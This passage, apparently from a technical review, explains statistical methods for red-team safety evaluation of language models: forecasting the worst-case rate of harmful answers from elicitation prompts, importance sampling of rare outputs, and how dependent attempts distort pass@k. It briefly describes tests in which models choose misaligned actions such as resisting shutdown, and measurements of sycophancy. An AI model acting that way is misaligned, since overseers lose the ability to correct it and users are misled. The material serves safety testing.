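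The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three standard distributions after rescaling. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of the probability of exceeding a value is almost a straight line at high values. They support this choice by analogy with training, because picking the worst of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimisation. When a model trains for longer, the logarithm of its average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. The analogy is weak evidence, so the method's credibility depends on its test results.

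The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the worst test prompt still scored −2, a slope of −3 would lower the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 48% to 20%, and a slope of −1.5 would raise it to 71%. With only ten scores, chance could change the slope by that much. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set, and list uncertainty estimates among future improvements.

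### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts on each of 19 chemical and biological topics, all meant to draw out harmful information. Jones and colleagues measured p for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to make forecasts, and compared these forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

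For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, from typical prompts as well as extreme ones (the log-normal method). The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from a second experiment, described below.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Log-normal method |
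|---|---|---|
| p for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: p for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts with p above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude corresponds to a factor of 50. However, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the true values were extremely small, and a large relative error in such values has little practical effect. The average absolute error was below two percentage points.

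Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 lowered the average error by about 0.7 for the line and by less than 0.1 for the log-normal method. The line also underestimated the worst prompt less often, 34% of the time against 72% for the log-normal method, so it was less likely to give false reassurance. The tail of a normal distribution falls away faster than a straight line on this scale, which would explain the difference.

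For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific output or keyword from the model's token probabilities. This is precise and takes little compute, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. So they also ran a smaller test, sampling 100 or 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looking for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest p in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3. When no test prompt had p above 0.5 but a deployed one did, the line predicted this 75% of the time. The result is encouraging, though these deployments had at most 10,000 prompts and their worst prompts had large values of p, which are easier to forecast.

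In the second experiment, Jones and colleagues used ordinary system prompts instead of harmful requests. They generated about 100,000 of them, such as instructions to act as a legal assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The line beat the log-normal method on single questions, but its advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test set had p above 0.5, which is when a forecast would matter most. In those cases, the average absolute error was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the log-normal method. On averages and similar summaries over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

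The forecasts were also used to choose which of two models should write test prompts: a cheap one that could produce many, or an expensive one that could produce fewer but better prompts. The forecasts chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

All these deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test set, and their prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. A forecast for a billion real prompts would have to extrapolate to a much larger scale and to prompts much less like those tested.

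### Why the forecasts err

Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be somewhat too high, and more so for larger deployments. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method has this tendency even when the true tail is exactly a straight line.

They measure the error in units of −1/a, the amount by which the score rises when log n rises by 1. With ten test scores, the forecast is too high by an average of 0.79 units when the deployment is ten times as large as the test set, 1.53 units when it is 100 times as large, and 2.26 units when it is 1,000 times as large. A simulation with a million trials per ratio confirmed their calculation.

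The bias has two causes. Both flatten the fitted line, which raises the forecast because a flatter line reaches 1/n at a higher score. First, the fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, but on average the highest score is 0.58 units above that level. The tenth-highest score is only 0.05 units above the level that ten prompts in 1,000 exceed. Second, chance scatter in the ten scores flattens the line further, because a regression of log survival on score becomes flatter as the scores spread out.

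In the example above, a unit is 0.5. If that line were the true one, the worst of 100,000 deployed prompts would have an average score of 0.59, or a p of about 57%. This is higher than the 48% in the table because the table gives the level that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds, and the worst of 100,000 prompts is above that level 63% of the time. The average forecast from 1,000 test prompts would be 1.35, or about 77%. The forecast would therefore be too high on average, which is better for a safety evaluation than being too low.

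A second error arises if the true tail is curved. The forecast will be too high if high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly. A score with a ceiling is an extreme case of the forecast being too high, because the line continues past the ceiling.

Schwarzer and Niekum examined the tails of real data by scoring conversations between users and chatbots on several measures. They forecast from 5,000 prompts to 50,000, where the built-in bias alone would be 0.79 units. The average error ranged from −0.66 units for a measure of how improbable the text was to +2.46 for toxicity, so an evaluator can't correct every forecast by subtracting the same amount.

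The most dangerous error occurs when the test set misses a rare group of bad prompts. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 prompts is in such a group, and that each of these has p = 0.95. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 prompts includes about ten. If the other prompts follow the line in the example, an evaluator who missed the group would expect about four occurrences when users send each prompt once, but the true average would be about 13.

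The ten highest test scores contain no sign of the missing group, so fitting the line better would not help. More attempts on the tested prompts would not help either. The evaluator would need about 30,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the group. If 1,000 prompts include none from some bad group, the 95% upper limit on that group's share is 0.3%, which allows up to 300 such prompts in a deployment of 100,000.

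### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its rare behaviour is easier to forecast. They fine-tune it to reduce the squared forecast error and block any change that would reduce the error by making a prompt riskier.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, was given a secret password and told not to reveal it. The risk for each prompt was the probability that the model's next token would be the password. About 0.3% of the prompts came from a group with much higher risk, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained about three.

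After the forecast training, the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt was about 60 times smaller on passwords the model had not seen in training. The typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. Training the model directly to keep passwords secret reduced the squared error less than 20-fold, even when the researchers also recalibrated the forecast. Both kinds of training lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, but the forecast training changed the model's responses to ordinary prompts far less.

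The benefit was much smaller on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The squared error fell only 1.44-fold over three runs, and the typical error fell from a factor of about 12 to about 9. This is partly because the forecasts for the larger model were better to begin with.

The held-out passwords were new, but the dangerous prompts were of the same kind as those used in training. The experiment therefore shows that developers can reduce the error from a rare group they already know about, but it is weak evidence that the training would help with a group nobody has found.

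### Measuring very small probabilities

The line requires a value of p for each of the ten worst test prompts, and some of these values can be tiny. In the example, the tenth-worst of 1,000 prompts has a p of about 7 in 100 billion, which is too small to measure with any practical number of attempts. With 10,000 test prompts, p for the ten worst would range from 9.6% down to 0.06%. An evaluator who can only sample outputs may therefore learn more from adding prompts than from adding attempts. Jones and colleagues also suggest abandoning a prompt once it clearly won't be among the worst.

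Direct sampling takes many attempts even for less extreme values of p. If p is 0.0001, the evaluator needs about 110,000 attempts to bring the standard error down to 30% of p.

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing outputs from a second model, called the proposal, on which the behaviour is common. Each output that shows the behaviour receives a weight,

weight = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the proposal),

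and the estimate of p is the sum of the weights divided by the total number of outputs drawn. The proposal produces some outputs too often, and the weights cancel this exactly on average.

Suppose the original model shows a behaviour with probability p = 0.0001 and the proposal shows it in 20% of outputs. If the outputs that show the behaviour all have equal weights, each weight is 0.0005. In 500 outputs from the proposal, about 100 show the behaviour, so the estimate of p is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. With 500 outputs from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of never seeing the behaviour.

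The method can fail badly if the proposal rarely produces some of the relevant outputs, even though its estimates are still right on average. Suppose half of the original model's p comes from a kind of answer that the proposal gives only once in a million outputs. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the rare sample where that answer does appear, its weight of 50 raises the estimate to 10%.

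Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on 313 harmful requests and five open models with safety training. Their proposals, the models they sampled from, were altered versions of the same five models. They chose settings that kept each proposal close to the original, partly by mixing the two models' token probabilities. This mixing ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original can.

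Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most probable token, and to 74% at least once when each request was sampled directly 10,000 times. Importance sampling matched the probabilities from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples.

But at that level, 10,000 direct attempts produce only one success on average, so the comparison can't show how accurate the method is for rarer behaviour. Importance sampling also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, because it estimates how often the judge reports harm.

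In the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they measure several mixtures of it and the original model. They found that the logarithm of the success rate falls roughly in a straight line as the mixture moves towards the original, so they measure the rate where it is high enough to observe and extend the line to the original model.

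For example, the rate might be 10% when the original model makes up 60% of the mixture and 1% when it makes up 70%. If each further ten points also divided the rate by ten, the forecast for the original model would be 0.001%. But if the 1% came from one success in 100 attempts, a second success would have made the forecast 16 times as high. The real procedure uses more mixtures, which reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

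Pernice and Aranguri's claim of 30 times fewer attempts is about how well their method sorts prompts. They took prompts that Qwen 3 4B had refused in all 100 attempts, and split them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never complied with. They then measured how often each method gave a higher estimate to a prompt from the first group than to one from the second. Multiplying all of a method's estimates by 1,000 would not change its score, so the test does not measure how accurate the estimated rates are. The figure is therefore not comparable with the saving of 10 to 20 times for importance sampling, although importance sampling did worse on this sorting test. They tested only one model and warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings.

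*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts to text the simulation methods that physicists have long used for events too rare to observe directly. The program starts with one output, cuts it at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours more extreme outputs. Repeating this many times moves the text into the tail of the distribution. The researchers run the procedure several times, varying how strongly the rule favours extreme outputs, and combine the results with weights that undo this preference.

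*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests this method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, measuring how often it produces text that is very hard to read. The paper reports that 8 million generations were enough to study outputs that should occur once in 100 trillion. Nobody can check that figure by direct sampling. The generations also contain less information than the same number of independent draws, because successive outputs share most of their text. Readability suits the method because it changes gradually. A behaviour that is either present or absent gives the method no direction to follow unless the evaluator finds a graded measure that correlates with it.

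Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea without a second model. They periodically shift sampling toward unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In methods of this kind, when the program replaces an unfinished output with ten copies, each copy gets a tenth of the original's weight, so the copying doesn't inflate the estimate. The researchers report that their method was more efficient than direct sampling on safety tasks with both small and large models.

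| Method | What it needs | Reported result | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A second model on which the behaviour is common, and both models' token probabilities | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Direct sampling can't confirm values far below 0.0001 |
| Mixing two models | The same | Up to 30 times fewer attempts | The test measured sorting, on one model |
| Rare-event simulation | A graded measure of the behaviour | One-in-100-trillion outputs from 8 million generations | A very small model and no direct check |

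These methods all estimate p for a prompt that the evaluator has already chosen, so they cannot find a group of prompts that cause bad behaviour but were left out of the test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, estimates how often a prompt drawn at random from a given distribution makes a particular token the model's most probable output. The paper is part of the Alignment Research Center's work on estimating very low probabilities. Importance sampling worked best in its tests too. The paper's approach can in principle account for prompts that nobody has tried, but it requires an exact mathematical description of the prompt distribution, which evaluators do not have for real users. It also covers only single-token outputs, whereas most harmful behaviour takes many tokens and can be worded in many ways.

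## When attempts depend on one another

Nearly every estimate so far has treated attempts as independent. In practice, attempts may share a server, a conversation or a set of files, and an agent may learn from its earlier failures. These links can make pass@k much lower or higher than 1 − (1 − p)^k. They also tend to make an evaluation less informative than one with the same number of independent attempts.

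### How attempts become linked

An agent that operates a computer may create files, change settings or delete records, and the next attempt on the same machine starts from whatever the last one left. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) argues that pass@k does not suit such agents, because it was meant for candidate programs that an evaluator can run in isolation. The paper adds that on a benchmark that never changes, pass@k equals the expected score of a program that stores one successful run and replays it blindly. Restoring the machine before each attempt makes pass@k valid again, but the result then describes what the agent can do with a fresh start each time. A user whose agent has emailed the wrong customer can't start afresh.

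Attempts can also share an external condition, such as the computing resources available to them. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. If the smaller setup made every task slightly harder, pass@k would hardly change. But if a few tasks needed more memory than that setup had, p would be 0 on those tasks, and more attempts would not solve them.

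Attempts can also depend on one another because of how language models work. A model may repeat or avoid answers it gave earlier in the same conversation, and each item in a list depends on the items before it. A cache may return a stored answer instead of a new one. Agents working in parallel may read each other's notes, so one wrong diagnosis can mislead them all. Evaluators also make attempts dependent when they show an agent its earlier errors or stop as soon as it succeeds.

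### Why a shared condition lowers pass@k

Suppose an attempt at some problem succeeds with probability p = 0.2 in half of all sessions, and with p = 0 in the other half because a tool failed to load. The average p is 0.1. The probability of at least one success in ten attempts in the same session is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 45%, but the i.i.d. formula gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models agent runs as Markov chains, which are random processes whose next step depends only on their current state. It states the general result that if attempts share a random condition and are independent once that condition is fixed, the true pass@k is at most the value the i.i.d. formula gives for the same average p.

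To prove this, note that under a given condition all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The overall chance of failure is the average of this quantity over the possible conditions. The graph of (1 − p)^k is convex, which means that it never falls below any of its tangent lines. Take the tangent at the average p. Because a tangent is straight, its average height over all conditions equals its height at the average p, which is (1 − average p)^k. The curve is at least as high as the tangent everywhere, so

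average of (1 − p)^k ≥ (1 − average p)^k.

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the result. When k = 2, the two sides differ by the variance of p across conditions. By the same inequality, a benchmark whose problems differ in p has lower expected coverage than one whose problems all have the average p.

Opening new sessions recovers most of the loss. The table divides the attempts equally between sessions.

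| Sessions | Chance of success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.7% |

Within a single session, 90 extra attempts raise the chance of success by only five percentage points, because half of all sessions cannot succeed. An evaluator worried about an attacker who can restart at will should therefore use many sessions.

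The unbiased estimator of pass@k does not correct for a shared session. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that the groups of k attempts the estimator counts are distinct from k future independent attempts. If all ten attempts come from one session, it estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts within a session succeeds. For k = 5, its estimates would average 34%, while at least one of five attempts in separate sessions would succeed 41% of the time. More than half of evaluators would see no successes and report 0%.

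*Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks its inequality only on simulated runs. The proof is enough to support the theorem, but the simulations can't show how strongly real agents' attempts depend on one another.

### When dependence raises pass@k

Dependence can also help. Suppose a problem has ten plausible approaches, only one of which works, and the model cannot identify it in advance. If each attempt picks an approach at random, p is 0.1 and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. If each attempt avoids the approaches already tried, one of the ten always succeeds. The average p is 0.1 in every row of the next table.

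| How ten attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All repeat the first attempt | 10% |
| All share a session, as in the example above | 45% |
| Independent | 65% |
| Each takes a different approach | 100% |

When every attempt has the same overall p, pass@k lies between p and k × p. The upper limit holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. When successes are rare, avoiding repetition therefore helps very little compared with making independent attempts. With p = 0.0001, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 0.995%, and even perfect variety could raise this only to 1%.

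*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tested PoolDPP, a method that draws a pool of candidate answers and selects ones that are individually probable but differ in meaning. The selected solutions were more varied, but they did not solve more problems on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Both versions of PoolDPP had a pass@10 of 91.5%, compared with 92.5% for ordinary sampling at its best setting. Only 50.2% of individual solutions were correct in the most varied selection, compared with 68.2% for ordinary sampling, so the added variety made up for most of the loss in quality.

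PoolDPP did better when the aim was to find several valid answers. On Ambrosia, a set of ambiguous requests that each have up to three valid database queries, it generally found more of the valid readings than ordinary sampling did at similar precision, though ordinary sampling was best when precision mattered most. PoolDPP can only select answers that are already in its pool, and the pools contained at most 42% of the valid readings on average.

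Selecting ten answers from a larger pool also takes more compute than generating only ten. If answers are easy to verify, someone could check the whole pool and find at least as many successes as they would by checking ten answers from it. Diverse selection makes more sense when a person has to read each answer.

Learning from failure can help much more, because it raises p. Suppose an agent's first try succeeds with probability 0.02, and each failure it reads adds 0.02 to the probability for the next try. Ten tries then succeed at least once 69% of the time, compared with 18% if they are independent. Reading earlier work can also lower p, since the agent may become attached to a wrong idea.

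*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a measure, PASS@(k,T), that separates learning from resampling. It is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each run has up to T rounds of interaction with its environment. In the example, 30 tries can produce very different results depending on how the evaluator divides them into runs.

| Independent runs (k) | Linked tries in each run (T) | Chance of at least one success |
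|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 45% |
| 10 | 3 | 71% |
| 3 | 10 | 97% |

The pass@k formula still works if the evaluator counts each complete run as one attempt, whatever feedback the agent receives during the run. By the same rule, a run by a team of agents that share notes counts as one attempt.

### Stopping at the first success

Evaluators can save money by capping the number of attempts at each problem and stopping as soon as the model solves it. Stopping early inflates the observed success rate, as in the earlier example of sampling until the first success. The unbiased estimator of pass@k also fails, because it relies on a success being equally likely anywhere in the sequence, and with early stopping a success always comes last.

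If the log records the order of attempts, the evaluator can instead calculate the share of problems solved by the kth attempt, for any k up to the maximum. This estimate is unbiased because stopping after a success cannot change whether one came within the first k attempts. It is noisier than an estimate from all possible groups of k attempts, but it requires fewer attempts.

To estimate p itself, the evaluator can continue until the second success, then divide 1 by one less than the number of attempts. If the second success comes on the 21st attempt, the estimate is 1/20, or 5%. These estimates average out to the true p as long as the evaluator always continues to the second success.

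Selective retries cause a similar bias. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and an evaluator reruns half of the failures because they look like technical faults, the recorded success rate rises to 14.5%.

The evaluation protocol in *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up agent training, guards against this. It allows a retry only when an infrastructure fault has invalidated an attempt, and keeps every retry in the record. Mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures. If a task never becomes available, the evaluation remains incomplete, so dropping it can't improve the score.

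### How much information dependent attempts carry

Dependence also affects the precision of an estimate. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, which is the actual variance of an average divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's work in 1965.

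Suppose a batch contains m attempts, each outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes in the batch have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is mσ² from the individual outcomes plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average. Dividing again by σ²/m, the variance for independent attempts, gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Qiu used this formula to predict the loss of precision when problems share a source. The correlation ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between batches. The effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by the design effect, and confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect.

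In the session example, p has a variance of 0.01 between sessions, and a single outcome has a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. So ρ is 0.11, and ten attempts in a session have a design effect of 2, which means they give as much information about the average p as five independent attempts. As a session grows longer, its effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, which is 9 here, so even a thousand attempts in one session give less information than nine attempts in separate sessions.

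The loss can be large in real evaluations. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. The responses came from only 350 prompts, which Keough gave to every model under three sets of instructions. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, so the 8,830 responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Keough acknowledges that the paper's confidence intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 2.3.

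The correlation may be higher for any one of these models. Keough pooled all eight models and all three sets of instructions, so differences between them count as variation within a prompt, which lowers ρ. The data also include 433 extra rows from rerunning 136 combinations of model, prompt and instructions. Of these, 87 appear five times and so have five times the normal weight in every average, but removing the repeats barely changed the results.

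Other studies report similar or larger losses. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each prompt to examine which people language models name. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 questions based on each rule. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each item ten times.

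| Source | What forms a batch | Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keough | Responses to one prompt | 0.17 | 5.2 | 1,716 of 8,830 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Answers to one prompt | 0.26 | 5.9 | 407 of 2,400 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Questions from one rule | About 0.90 | About 40 | 127 to 133 in total |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Ratings of one item | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.4 | 1.1 to 1.8 of 10 |

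The last row matters for verifiers because ten ratings by the same judge carry less information than two independent ratings. A majority vote among the ten will therefore leave most of the judge's mistakes in place.

The right correction depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The design effects for prompts apply when the evaluator wants to generalise to new prompts. When models are compared on the same prompts, differences between prompts largely cancel out, and *Who Gets Named* warns that applying the design effect would then correct in the wrong direction. In Keough's data, a test that compared model generations prompt by prompt still found clear differences between the generations.

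Published results may not contain enough detail for a correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test in which a developer sampled 1,640 responses, five per prompt, but reported only how many prompts produced a failure. Readers can't work out the failure rate per response, which is what matters to users. The developer mentioned that the model was disrupted in about half of its responses to one flagged prompt, a sign that failures were concentrated on particular prompts.

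### A hundred failures in ten batches

Dependence matters most when every attempt fails. After 100 independent failures, the 95% upper limit on p is 3%. But if the attempts came in ten batches of ten, and all the attempts in a batch were bound to have the same result, the 100 failures count as only ten independent ones, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

When attempts are partly dependent, an evaluator could put the effective sample size into the usual formula. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this kind of substitution a rough heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model. In this case, p would vary between batches instead of between problems. The table gives both limits for 100 failures in ten batches of ten.

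| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Limit from effective sample size | Limit from beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 53 | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15% | 10% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

When no attempt succeeds, the batches all look the same, so the evaluator can't tell from the failures which row applies and has to estimate ρ from other problems on which the model sometimes succeeded. An evaluator who cannot rule out complete dependence should report 26%.

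### Duplicates, lists and missing mass

Unseen-species estimators are especially sensitive to dependence, because a single duplicate can turn an item seen once into an item seen twice. Suppose a faulty cache returns every answer twice, so that 500 separate answers look like 1,000. If 60 security flaws appeared exactly once among the 500, Good–Turing estimates the missing mass at 12%. In the doubled record, those 60 flaws appear twice and nothing appears once, so Good–Turing estimates a missing mass of zero and Chao's formula estimates zero unseen flaws.

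Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) considers a process that produces each outcome at least twice in a row before drawing another. Only the first and last outcomes in the record can appear just once, so the Good–Turing estimate approaches zero as the record grows. Yet if each outcome is equally likely to appear two, three or four times in a row, and the set of possible outcomes is very large, about a third of observations are new outcomes.

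*Just Wing It* (2024) finds the same kind of permanent error in Markov chains that tend to stay in their current state, and develops an estimator that accounts for it. An agent's attempts could follow this pattern if it keeps returning to a flaw it found earlier in a conversation.

Lists that avoid repetition distort the frequencies in the opposite direction. Suppose a model names the same flaw in 60% of single answers. A list of ten different flaws can include it only once, so it makes up at most 10% of the entries, and rarer flaws fill the other nine places. Applying Good–Turing to the entries, as KnowSum does with lists of theorems, estimates the chance that a list entry is new, which can be much higher than the chance that a single answer is new.

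A model can also balance how often each outcome appears within a response. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models information about a distribution and asked for many samples from it in one response. Some models matched the distribution closely, but that does not make their samples independent. A model that always wrote five heads and five tails would match the odds of a fair coin perfectly, but ten real flips produce exactly five heads only about 25% of the time.

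Counting each response as one sampling unit, as suggested for KnowSum's lists, avoids this problem. If the responses are i.i.d., the Good–Turing argument applies to whole responses, even if the items within a response depend on one another. The number of items found in only one response, divided by the number of responses, then estimates how many new items the next response will add.

Suppose 100 lists contain 40 flaws that each appear in only one list. The next list should add 0.4 new flaws on average. If the 40 flaws come from 40 lists, the standard error of this estimate is roughly 0.05, and about 40% of further lists should contain a new flaw. If they come from four lists with ten each, the standard error is about 0.2, and only about 4% of further lists should contain a new flaw.

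When responses influence each other, the evaluator needs to count in units larger than a single response. If the responses share a conversation, the evaluator should count how many conversations each item appears in.

### Checking for dependence

One check for dependence compares the variation between sessions with what chance would produce. Suppose ten sessions of ten attempts have 0, 0, 3, 0, 2, 1, 0, 4, 0 and 0 successes. If the attempts were independent, with a success probability of 0.1, the variance between sessions would be about 0.9. The observed variance is 2.2, and a chi-square test gives about a 1% probability of at least this much variation by chance. With only ten sessions, the check would miss a design effect of 2 about half the time.

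*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests comparing p^k with the observed chance that k attempts all succeed. A shared condition makes it more common for all k to succeed, because p^k is also convex. In the ten sessions above, both attempts succeeded in 10 of the 450 same-session pairs, or 2.2%, compared with 0.1², or 1%.

This comparison works only within a single problem, because differences in difficulty between problems produce the same gap. In one setting of *Bank-World*, a Claude Opus model has an estimated 32.7% chance of succeeding in two attempts out of two, and a 27.2% chance of succeeding in four out of four. If attempts were independent and every task had the same p, the figure for four attempts would be 0.327², or 10.7%. The gap would exist even if all the attempts were independent, because the model is much more likely to succeed on some of the banking tasks than on others.

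Whole runs of a benchmark can also serve as batches. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran 500 agent tasks ten times each and recorded a success rate for every run. If attempts are independent and p(1 − p) averages 0.1 over 500 tasks, the score should have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points across runs. A larger spread would suggest that something affected many tasks at once, such as a slow server.

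For species counts, an evaluator can draw the accumulation curve with the answers in their original order and again after shuffling them. Suppose a model gave 500 different answers and the software recorded each one twice in a row. The first 500 entries would contain 250 different answers in the original order, but about 375 in a random order. If the original curve is below the shuffled one, that suggests similar answers arrived together. If it is above, that suggests the model avoided its recent answers. A change of model or prompt partway through can also separate the curves, so this check does not identify the cause.

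Comparing attempts within the data cannot reveal a condition that they all shared. If the same tool was broken in every session, the sessions would look alike and the two curves would coincide.

### Reducing and allowing for dependence

Starting each attempt in a fresh session removes links through files, conversation history and feedback, but not the effect of a server or software setup that stays the same. Running batches of attempts on different days and machines lets an evaluator measure that effect as variation between batches.

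If opening a session takes substantial resources, the formula for dividing attempts between problems applies to sessions too. In the session example, p has a variance of 0.01 between sessions, and p(1 − p) averages 0.08. If opening a session takes the same resources as two attempts, the most efficient way to estimate the average p is to make √(2 × 0.08/0.01) = 4 attempts per session.

Fresh sessions may not represent how people use a model. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that an assessment must define where a task begins and ends and what is reset between tasks. For example, a customer may need several turns with a support assistant to resolve a billing dispute. Sampling whole conversations would measure how often the assistant succeeds, while sampling isolated answers would miss errors that build up over several turns.

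When the data already contain batches, a cluster bootstrap gives more realistic error bars than treating each attempt as independent. It draws whole batches at random with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. In *Who Gets Named*, resampling individual responses instead of whole prompts understated the width of the confidence intervals by about a third.

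Qiu notes that the cluster bootstrap understates the error when there are few batches. Corrections for small samples help, but they still rely on the batches that happen to be in the data. Evaluators also can't count on a small pilot study to estimate ρ precisely, because simulations of medical trials found that pilots are usually too small for this. If every attempt has failed, every resample contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

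A hierarchical model can handle this case by estimating ρ from other problems. It gives each problem an average p and lets p vary between sessions, so it can forecast pass@k however the attempts are divided between sessions. But it must assume a shape for the distribution of p across sessions. In the session example, p is 0.2 in half the sessions and 0 in the rest. A Beta(0.8, 7.2) distribution has the same average p and the same ρ, but no sessions in which success is impossible. For 100 attempts in one session, the true pass@100 is 50%, while the beta distribution gives 89%. If the attempts are divided between ten sessions, both give over 99%. Using more sessions therefore makes the forecast depend less on the assumed shape, which is hard to check.

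## When attempts come from different distributions

Attempts can be independent and still come from different samplers. An evaluator may reword the prompt partway through, mix several temperatures, or continue testing after the developer has updated the model. Pooling such attempts estimates the success rate of a mixture of samplers that perhaps nobody will use. Testing a different sampler from the one users will get can be worse, because thousands of failures in the test may put no limit on the success rate users see.

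### Mixing prompts

Suppose a problem has p = 0.2 under prompt A and p = 0 under prompt B. If an evaluator makes five attempts with each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The i.i.d. formula, applied to the average p of 0.1, gives 65% for the same ten attempts.

When the mixture is fixed in advance, the chance of at least one success is never lower than the formula gives. The probability that every attempt fails is the product of the individual failure probabilities. For a given average, that product is largest when the probabilities are all equal, so unequal ones make it less likely that every attempt fails. For example, with one attempt on each of two prompts whose failure probabilities are 0.8 and 1, both attempts fail with probability 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. Two attempts at the average success probability of 0.1 would both fail with probability 0.9² = 0.81.

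In the previous section, variation in p between sessions lowered pass@k. All the attempts there shared one randomly chosen condition, whereas here the evaluator makes sure to use both prompts.

| How ten attempts use the two prompts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One prompt, picked at random, for all ten | 45% |
| A prompt picked at random for each attempt | 65% |
| Five attempts with each prompt | 67% |
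| All ten with prompt A | 89% |

Most of the benefit comes from using both prompts instead of one for every attempt. Fixing in advance how many attempts each prompt gets adds little, and almost nothing when successes are rare. With p = 0.002 under A, 0 under B and 100 attempts, the second and third rows would both be 9.5%.

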